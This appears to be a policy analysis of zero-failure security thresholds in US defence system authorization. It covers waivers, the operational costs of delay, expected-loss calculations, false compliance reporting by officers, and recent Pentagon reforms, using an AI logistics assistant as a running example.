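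A company can get a perfect score and still have known weaknesses. Assessors treat a requirement as met if the company has described a lasting exception and any mitigations in its security plan, or is dealing with a temporary deficiency through a proper plan. The department's chief information officer can also rule that a different safeguard is equally effective. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that department leaders can waive CMMC requirements if outside factors cause significant problems. The office warned that frequent waivers could undermine the scheme's purpose of verifying that companies follow the rules.

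### Who can relax the rule

If an authorizing official can waive a zero threshold in an afternoon, it can be much less strict than one with the same wording that nobody can waive.

| Strictness | Example | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| The AO can waive it | An open CAT I finding under the 2022 instruction | The AO, although the CIO must record agreement or disagreement if the system's risk is high |
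| A higher official must approve | The Army's 2025 rules on cybersecurity service providers | The Army's CIO |
| Nobody can waive it | The department's July 2026 memorandum on those providers | Nobody |

A cybersecurity service provider monitors other organisations' systems for attacks and helps to investigate them. Under the U.S. Army's *Cybersecurity Service Providers Alignment Guidance* (2025), the provider and the system's owner agree how closely to monitor the system and what it must log, based on how critical the system's mission is. An owner who wants an exception must send the Army's CIO a justification that includes the effects on cost and mission, and the decision depends on the cybersecurity risk.

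Under the stricter Directive-type Memorandum 26-003 (July 2026), alignment to a provider "cannot be waived or risk accepted", including for AI systems. An Army exception of the earlier kind would appear to conflict with this rule. The logistics assistant must have a provider even if the AO considers its tyre records harmless and the monitoring expensive.

Monitoring suits an absolute rule because a command can always comply, given money and time, and an auditor can check compliance by asking for the agreement. Monitoring also makes the other counts more reliable. Officials can guarantee the safeguard that the memorandum requires more easily than they can guarantee the absence of an event, and none could promise that a bypass will never occur.

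For the assistant, the command might let the AO accept CAT I findings for up to six months, require the CIO's approval for any planned processing abroad, and allow no waiver for administrative consoles without a login. A programme should have few rules that allow no waiver. If it has 30 and one of them blocks an urgent mission, officials will look for a way round it, perhaps by redefining the event.

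### What a failure costs the system

A threshold's strictness also depends on what happens when a system fails it. The U.S. Army memorandum *Denial of Authorization to Operate for Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting Systems* (25 August 2025) sets one of the harshest consequences. It followed repeated audit findings about weak security in systems that feed the Army's financial reports. Inspectors visit with one to two weeks' notice and check 45 controls, including account management, user authentication and vulnerability scanning. If a system fails, the Army's CIO denies it authorization to operate, and the system goes offline.

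The CIO makes the decision, so an AO who is close to the system's users cannot soften it. But the CIO lifts the denial once the system's AO, working with the network's AO, has provided a detailed plan for complying, even if some controls do not work yet. The memorandum requires systems to implement the whole set of controls, but it is not entirely clear whether a single missing control fails the inspection. The memorandum applies only to financial reporting systems, so the logistics assistant would be covered only if it became one, for example by supplying inventory values to the Army's accounts.

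A milder response is to withdraw a system's continuous authorization. Normally, an authorizing official reauthorizes a system periodically. Under a continuous authorization, a team can release new software as often as it likes while automated monitoring checks the risk. DoD's February 2022 memorandum gives these authorizations no expiry date, provided the system maintains the required level of security.

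DoD's 2024 *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* set a zero threshold for entry. An applicant needs a current authorization to operate (ATO) with no "High" or "Very High" findings. This condition makes no exception for findings whose risk an AO has accepted, so it is stricter than a limit of zero unaccepted findings. In the earlier example, the depot link's accepted CAT I finding could make the assistant ineligible if assessors rated it "High".

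Once a system has entered continuous authorization, the rules leave more room for judgement. The team's monitoring must include automated triggers at approved thresholds. If a problem exceeds them, the service provider or the security assessor may start a review, and the department's chief information security officer may then revoke the continuous authorization. The system can return to its original authorization to operate if the previous authorizing official approves. Clerks could then keep using the assistant, but its developers could no longer release new versions without a fresh review.

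The size of the penalty affects how reliably people apply it. An official may hesitate to shut down a supply tool during a deployment but readily agree to delay its next update. A zero threshold may therefore be more effective if crossing it triggers a modest, automatic response than if it calls for a shutdown that officials won't order.

The United Kingdom relies less on a separate official's signature. In 2023 its Ministry of Defence began replacing system accreditation with Secure by Design, under which each programme's senior responsible owner is accountable for cyber risk throughout the system's life. For risks to people's safety, British defence uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires further precautions until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Neither approach sets a number of permitted security failures. To require zero authentication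 bypasses, a British programme would probably write the limit into its own requirements and contracts, much as an American one does, but the person deciding whether to enforce it would also be responsible for delivering the system.

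## What zero thresholds cost in operations

In the British arrangement, the official who sets a strict limit also has to deliver the system, and so bears the burden of the limit directly. In the American process, the burden falls mostly on people who do not set the limit, such as a programme manager with a deadline or a clerk with an urgent order.

### Delay before a system reaches its users

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines why authorization takes so long. Carroll searched public and internal government sources but found no figures on how long an ATO takes, either for the whole process or for any stage. The brief therefore relies on official documents, congressional testimony, news reports and the accounts of AOs, programme managers and contractors.

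Its most specific figures come from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects. Some took as long as 36 months. In more than half, staff lost time waiting for credentials or access to an online portal. At least one programme at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, dealt with an AO who had a backlog of more than a year.

These figures show that long delays happen, but not how common they are. A maximum of 36 months does not indicate the average, and people measure delays from different starting points. Programme managers count from contract award, while AOs count from the day they receive a complete set of documents.

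Delay can do serious harm. A former intelligence officer quoted in the brief believed that software problems had led to civilian deaths while fixes for known faults waited for authorization. The brief gives no further details of the incident, but delayed fixes could plausibly lead to such deaths.

It is much less clear how much of the delay zero thresholds cause. Carroll concludes that the early steps take a disproportionate share of the time for a first ATO: finding an AO with the right authority, getting into the right portal and learning what that AO wants. A manager who spends four months looking for an AO would lose the same four months if the programme allowed five open CAT I findings instead of none. A zero threshold causes delay later, when the team has to fix the last finding or get a signature for it.

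A short, published list of zero thresholds might save time. Contractors now have to guess which of several hundred controls an AO cares about, and Carroll recommends that AOs publish the critical ones. A developer who knew before bidding that an unauthenticated console would block release could build the login first.

A zero threshold can also block an improvement. Suppose a new version of the logistics assistant fixes three CAT I weaknesses and introduces a new one. If the rule bars any release with an open finding, the command keeps running the old version with all three weaknesses. A better rule would compare the new version with the one already in use.

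AOs have little reason to weigh these harms. They answer for breaches, but according to Carroll no mechanism holds them accountable for the harm a delay causes. Congress has begun to change that with section 1521 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires department-wide deadlines, a way to appeal delayed authorizations and written reasons for delays. The section does not set how many findings are permitted, but an AO close to a deadline may accept a weakness they would otherwise have told the team to repair.

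### A system that is missing when people need it

Carroll argues that military units are far more likely to suffer from slow networks, failing software or restrictive settings than from a targeted cyberattack. The brief gives no figures for this, but the argument helps explain why users resist security rules that make a tool less dependable.

Take the rule that keeps the assistant's processing in Virginia. If the Virginia region is out of service 0.2% of the time, clerks lose the assistant for about 17.5 hours a year. If the assistant could switch to Ohio, and outages there were equally rare and independent, both regions would be down together for

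0.002 × 0.002 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.035 hours a year,

or about two minutes. (A fault in a login service that both regions share would make the real figure worse.)

The command loses 17 hours because the boundary includes only one region, not because the threshold is zero. The authorizing official (AO) could approve both regions, which are under US jurisdiction, and still keep the threshold for out-of-region processing events at zero.

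An adversary can also exploit a rule that shuts a system down after a single event. Suppose a foreign intelligence service finds a minor bypass in the assistant and knows that one confirmed event takes the whole tool offline. It could save the bypass for the first day of a large deployment and use it once, triggering a shutdown that would do more damage than the intrusion.

Closing only the affected route makes this tactic less rewarding. The command also needs a fallback, such as a read-only copy of the stock records that each depot refreshes every night. Clerks need to practise with it so that they aren't using it for the first time in an emergency.

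### When fielding with a known weakness costs less

Suppose a team finds a CAT I weakness in the assistant just before launch, and the repair will take a month. The command measures harm in units, each equal to a day's delay to one convoy. If the command fields the assistant now and repairs it while it is in use, there is a 1% chance that someone exploits the weakness during the month, causing 500 units of harm. Waiting avoids that risk but causes 8 units of harm to the mission.

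Expected loss from fielding now: 0.01 × 500 = 5

Cost of waiting: 8

Based on expected cost, the command should field the assistant. It should not if the chance of exploitation is above 8/500 = 1.6%, or if the loss is above 8/0.01 = 800 units. Few officials could tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1.6% a month, a command would need about 186 comparable months without a loss, which is more than 15 years for one system.

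Uncertainty does not always favour waiting, as the table shows.

| What officials believe | Expected loss from fielding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is 1% and the loss is 500 | 5 | Field |
| The chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5% | 5 | Field |
| The chance is probably 0.5%, but there is one chance in ten that it is 15% | 9.75 | Wait |
| The loss is probably 400, but there is one chance in 20 that it is 12,000 | 9.8 | Wait |
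| Either the chance is 0.2% and the loss 100, or the chance is 1.8% and the loss 900, with equal odds | 8.2 | Wait |

In the second row the errors cancel out, so the decision stays the same. In the third and fourth, a small possibility of something much worse raises the average. The last row has the same average chance (1%) and average loss (500) as the first, but waiting is now the slightly better choice because the high chance and the high loss occur together. This is a realistic worry because an adversary will try harder to break into a system that holds more valuable records.

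The command may have a better option than either choice. In the third row, suppose engineers could spend three days finding out whether the chance is 0.5% or 15%, while the repair continues. Waiting those three days would lose 0.8 units. Nine times in ten, the engineers would find that the chance is 0.5%, and the command would field the assistant with an expected loss of 2.5 units. If they found that it is 15%, the command would wait out the rest of the month and lose a further 7.2 units.

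0.8 + 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 7.2 ≈ 3.8

This is less than half the cost of waiting the full month. A zero threshold can therefore be worth having if it forces a three-day investigation, even if it would not be worth a month's delay.

Expected cost also treats a disaster as the sum of many small losses. Suppose 200 systems have the same weakness in a shared login service, and fielding them all carries a 1% chance of losing 100,000 units at once. The expected loss is 1,000, less than the 1,600 lost by waiting, so expected cost favors fielding them. But a military service that could absorb a steady loss of 1,000 might not recover from losing 100,000 at once.

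A defender of zero thresholds can add that these estimates are easy to manipulate. Officials can write down 1% if they want the tool or 2% if they don't, and they can exaggerate the harm from delay just as easily. With a threshold that an AO can waive, the estimates at least have a name attached, so that somebody can later compare them with what happened.

### What officers do when full compliance is impossible

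A strict rule may also lead people to falsely report compliance. The best-known evidence from the US military is *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a US Army War College study that began with mandatory training. An earlier War College count had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training into 256 available days, so even a commander who used every available day could have completed at most 86% of it.

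Wong and Gerras spoke with scores of officers and some civilians, including captains at two Army posts, staff officers in the Pentagon and former battalion and brigade commanders. Many began by denying they had ever made a false report, but hints to the contrary usually emerged after about 20 minutes. One captain described squads of nine in which the "smartest dude" took an online course nine times so that everybody had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were ready, knowing they would break down if anyone told him to move them.

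The people who received the reports often knew the reports were unreliable. One staff officer said of units that sent in false data, "Sure, I used to do it when I was down there." Wong and Gerras describe this as a mutually agreed deception, in which both sides keep up the appearance of full compliance because admitting a shortfall is seldom an option.

Officers justified false reports mainly by calling the requirement pointless, and sometimes by citing the mission or their troops' welfare. In a report on a possible brain injury, one captain changed how far a lieutenant had stood from an explosion because he feared that evacuating the lieutenant would leave his soldiers without a leader. The false distance deprived doctors of information they needed.

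The officers in the study were not a random sample, so it cannot show what share of reports were false. It also did not compare units under strict rules with units under lenient ones. It is more than a decade old and deals mainly with training, equipment and combat reports, although one example is officers who confirm that they have read a computer security policy after only glancing at it. A War College study had already found in 1970 that inaccurate reporting was widespread in the Army.

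The study's main lesson for security metrics is that requirements can be achievable individually but not together, as the training courses were. A programme may have enough staff to meet three zero thresholds but not 30. Wong and Gerras recommend that a central authority review the total load, that the Army use samples and audits instead of an officer's signature for minor matters, and that leaders accept an honest 85% in some areas. Accepting 85% suits patching or staff training but not authentication bypasses, where a command should accept an honest report of one event but keep the target at zero.

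### Reaching zero without repairing anything

A zero count can be dangerous even when no one makes a false statement. For example, a team whose assistant has five serious weaknesses can bring the count of unaccepted CAT I findings to zero through steps that may each be legitimate.

| Step | Weaknesses that leave the count | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer lowers a finding from CAT I to CAT II | 1 | A second count that uses DISA's original grades |
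| The team moves an old server outside the assistant's authorization boundary | 1 | A list of boundary changes, with the new owner of each part |
| The AO signs acceptances without asking for any protection in return | 2 | The number and age of acceptances |
| Nobody scans a new server | 1 | The share of machines and rules that somebody has checked |

The metric is now zero, but an attacker can still exploit five weaknesses. A programme can also look for a lenient authorizing official (AO) before any of this begins. Carroll describes "authorizing official shopping", in which programmes search for any AO who has time for them, and the lack of a public directory inadvertently rewards programmes that find an AO thought to ask for less.

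Burdensome paperwork can also discourage reporting. A senior officer told Wong and Gerras that soldiers did not report contact with the enemy because every contact required a slide presentation they considered useless. If every suspected bypass required a 40-page report, administrators would have a similar reason to label an unexplained request a routine status check. The first report of a possible event should take a few minutes, and the longer investigation should follow only after somebody has confirmed the event.

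### The Zero Defects programmes of the 1960s

The US defence industry tried a much broader campaign for zero failures in the 1960s. The Martin Company started the first Zero Defects programme in 1962 at its plant in Orlando, Florida, which built the Pershing missile for the Army. *Zero Defects*, an account by Martin's successor, Lockheed Martin, explains that mechanics could fix minor defects in aircraft during routine maintenance, but could not repair a rocket after launch.

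The Department of Defense encouraged others to copy the Zero Defects idea. Its *A Guide to Zero Defects* (1965) describes an appeal to workers' pride, meant to persuade them to do each job right the first time. Zero was a distant aim, and managers would set attainable goals along the way, such as halving a defect rate. Workers would fill in forms identifying the causes of errors so that supervisors could remove them. The programme had to be voluntary, the department would not write it into contracts, and it was "not a technique for censuring error".

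*An Analysis of Zero Defects Programs and Employee Motivation*, a master's thesis (Miller, 1970), collects some of the large improvements that companies reported from Zero Defects programmes. Martin reported 54% fewer defects and savings of $1.65 million in manufactured hardware over two years, and a naval shipyard reported that errors fell from 43.8 a week to 13.2. Miller warns that these were mainly early successes and that nobody had published long-run figures or full costs. The organisations were also reporting on their own programmes, and those with poor results had less reason to publish. Critics called the approach a gimmick that replaced sound management.

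Zero Defects programmes remained popular until the mid-1970s, when other quality methods displaced them, according to a Quality Digest article by a consultant who still teaches Zero Defects. Management methods often go out of fashion, so the decline doesn't show that the programmes failed, but their lasting effect on defects is unknown.

A Zero Defects programme lacked the automatic response that defines a zero threshold, but its designers understood that a count depends on people being willing to report errors. Wong and Gerras use the phrase "zero defects" for nearly the opposite, an Army whose officers feel unable to admit a shortfall. A command that wants administrators to report bypasses should direct its response at the faulty login route, not at whoever found it.

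### Exceptions that limit the damage

Several kinds of exception can reduce the cost of a strict rule, including compensating controls, also called mitigations. In the break-even case, suppose administrators could limit the faulty function to ten trained clerks at a cost of 1 unit, cutting the chance of exploitation from 1% to 0.2%.

1 + 0.002 × 500 = 2

That is less than the 5 for fielding without the restriction or the 8 for waiting. The AO still has to accept the remaining risk, and the 0.2% figure needs evidence, such as a test in which someone outside the group of ten tries to reach the function.

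A time-limited waiver lets the system run until a fixed date. The date matters because risk accumulates. At 1% a month, the expected loss after two months is about 10 units, already more than the 8 that the command would have paid to wait for the repair. If the AO renews the waiver for a year, the chance of an exploit reaches

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

and the expected loss is about 57 units. A decision that made sense for one month can therefore be a bad one for twelve, even if nothing about the weakness has changed. The person who considers a renewal should see the total for the whole period and not only the next month's 1%.

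Emergency authority allows a commander to override the response when there is no time to consult the AO. Suppose a bypass at two in the morning leads administrators to close the assistant's search page while a convoy is loading. The commander could order them to reopen it for 24 hours, record the reason and tell the AO at once, but the bypass would stay in the count.

The commander may understand the convoy's needs better than the AO does, but if the search page covers the depots of four commands, one commander would be accepting a risk to all four commands' data. The rule should therefore name the records that the commander's authority covers and exclude the few requirements that nobody may waive. If commanders use this authority every month, the command should ask whether its normal response shuts down too much.

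### Accepting another office's authorization

Reciprocity means one organisation accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it. An Army unit that wants an assistant the Air Force has already authorised could reuse the test results and examine only what differs, such as the unit's own connections and users. This saves time without allowing more failures if both organisations set the same limits.

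Authorizing officials (AOs) often do not accept each other's security authorizations. Carroll identifies three obstacles: AOs ask for different controls and documents even for similar systems; programmes cannot search for existing authorizations, and an AO who obtains one has to work through it by hand; and AOs have little to gain from trusting a colleague's decision. Congress has told the military to require officials to accept security evidence that another part of the department has already authorized, and a 2024 department guide sends disputes to the department's CIO. Even so, programmes frequently give up and write a new set of documents.

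Carroll recommends that, for defined classes of system, an authorization to operate from any authorizing official in the department should allow use throughout the military, backed by continuous testing. High-risk systems such as nuclear command and control would be excluded.

Such a rule could lower thresholds without anyone deciding to. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen AOs. If one of them accepts CAT I findings for a year at a time, and any AO's signature is valid everywhere, developers will try to get that AO's. Carroll's proposal guards against this by requiring every system to meet standard critical controls first. Those controls could include a few common zero thresholds, such as zero administrative consoles that work without a login. The region count would still need a local check, because the receiving unit may connect the assistant to a different backup service.

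### Continuous monitoring and the new framework

An ATO describes a system at one moment, but software changes every few weeks. Continuous authorizations depend on continuous monitoring to keep up with those changes. According to Carroll, such monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014 but is still among the least consistently practised parts of the process. It also helps mainly after the first ATO, when the programme has already completed the slowest steps.

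More frequent checking can make a zero threshold harder to meet. A yearly scan might find one setting that somebody changed the week before, while daily scans would also have found five others that people changed and corrected earlier in the year. The count rises although the servers are no less secure. A command that moves to daily scans should agree on a grace period first, or its staff will have a reason to prefer the yearly scan.

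The department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct on 24 September 2025. The construct has five phases and ten principles, and it centers on automation and continuous monitoring. Friedman (2025), in *Pentagon launches new cyber risk management approach focused on speed, continuous monitoring*, quotes the department as promising "real-time cyber defense at operational speed". Pomerleau, in *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework*, quotes the department as faulting the older framework for static checklists and manual work that slowed the delivery of secure systems.

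These announcements do not raise the permitted number of CAT I findings, bypasses or out-of-region events, so the construct appears to change the department's checks without changing what it allows. However, one of its principles directs attention to "critical controls", which an AO could read as permission to be more relaxed about the rest. Whether this weakens a particular threshold depends on which controls are listed as critical. Carroll considers the construct too new to judge, and expects it to help cloud software more than equipment, such as drones, that operates far from a data centre.

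In 2026 the department's CIO, Kirsten Davies, described a further overhaul of the risk framework and the ATO process. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reports that it will rely on continuous monitoring, make reciprocity a foundation and bring in commercial tools. Davies said that "compliance does not equal security" and that the department must "assume a level of compromise in a risk-prioritized way". Taken literally, the second remark means assuming that attackers are already inside the network, as zero trust does, and does not make any number of intrusions acceptable. Davies announced no change to any limit. The overhaul may affect strictness more through reciprocity, if organizations accept each other's lenient decisions as readily as careful ones.

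### Project Gatekeeper

The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026, automates part of the checking. A software company submits its code to an isolated copy of the Army's development environment and gets results in nearly real time (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). Companies currently need a Common Access Card to log in, but the Army plans to admit the wider public through Login.gov, the government's shared login service. It also plans to add leading AI models to strengthen the security tools, combine their reports and help decide which problems to fix first.

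Companies can use Gatekeeper before they have a contract, so it addresses some of the early uncertainty that Carroll blames for the longest delays. David Wright, chief architect of the Army's Software and Innovation Center, said the idea is "not to lessen the security requirements". By his account, Gatekeeper speeds up the checking without changing the thresholds.

A pass from Gatekeeper, however, covers less than an ATO. It shows that the code met the Army's tests, but it cannot show that a particular command will keep the data in Virginia, remove old accounts or protect the console it adds later. A company that can resubmit its code many times may also learn to satisfy the tests without fixing the underlying weakness. The Army could guard against that by keeping some tests secret and running them only once, before the software goes into use.

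### The people who check the reports

Audits, samples and planted failures all need staff, and the office that oversees AI across the department has few. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that by February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions for Responsible AI, the department's programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials told GAO that the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it reorganised, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the same findings.

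The finding suggests that few people in the central office are free to ask whether a zero reported by a military service is meaningful. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that this office provides guidance while the military services and agencies carry out most of the work. The finding does not show that authorizations are short of reviewers, because authorizing officials and their assessors work outside the central office.

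As a rough estimate, suppose a reviewer takes two hours to trace one finding from a raw scan to its repair or acceptance, and checks 20 findings for each AI use. Each use would then take 40 hours, or a quarter of one person's month. Three full-time reviewers could check 12 uses a month, but the department reported 378 as of February 2026. The services would have to check the rest themselves, so most of the people checking the zero counts would work for the organisations that report them.
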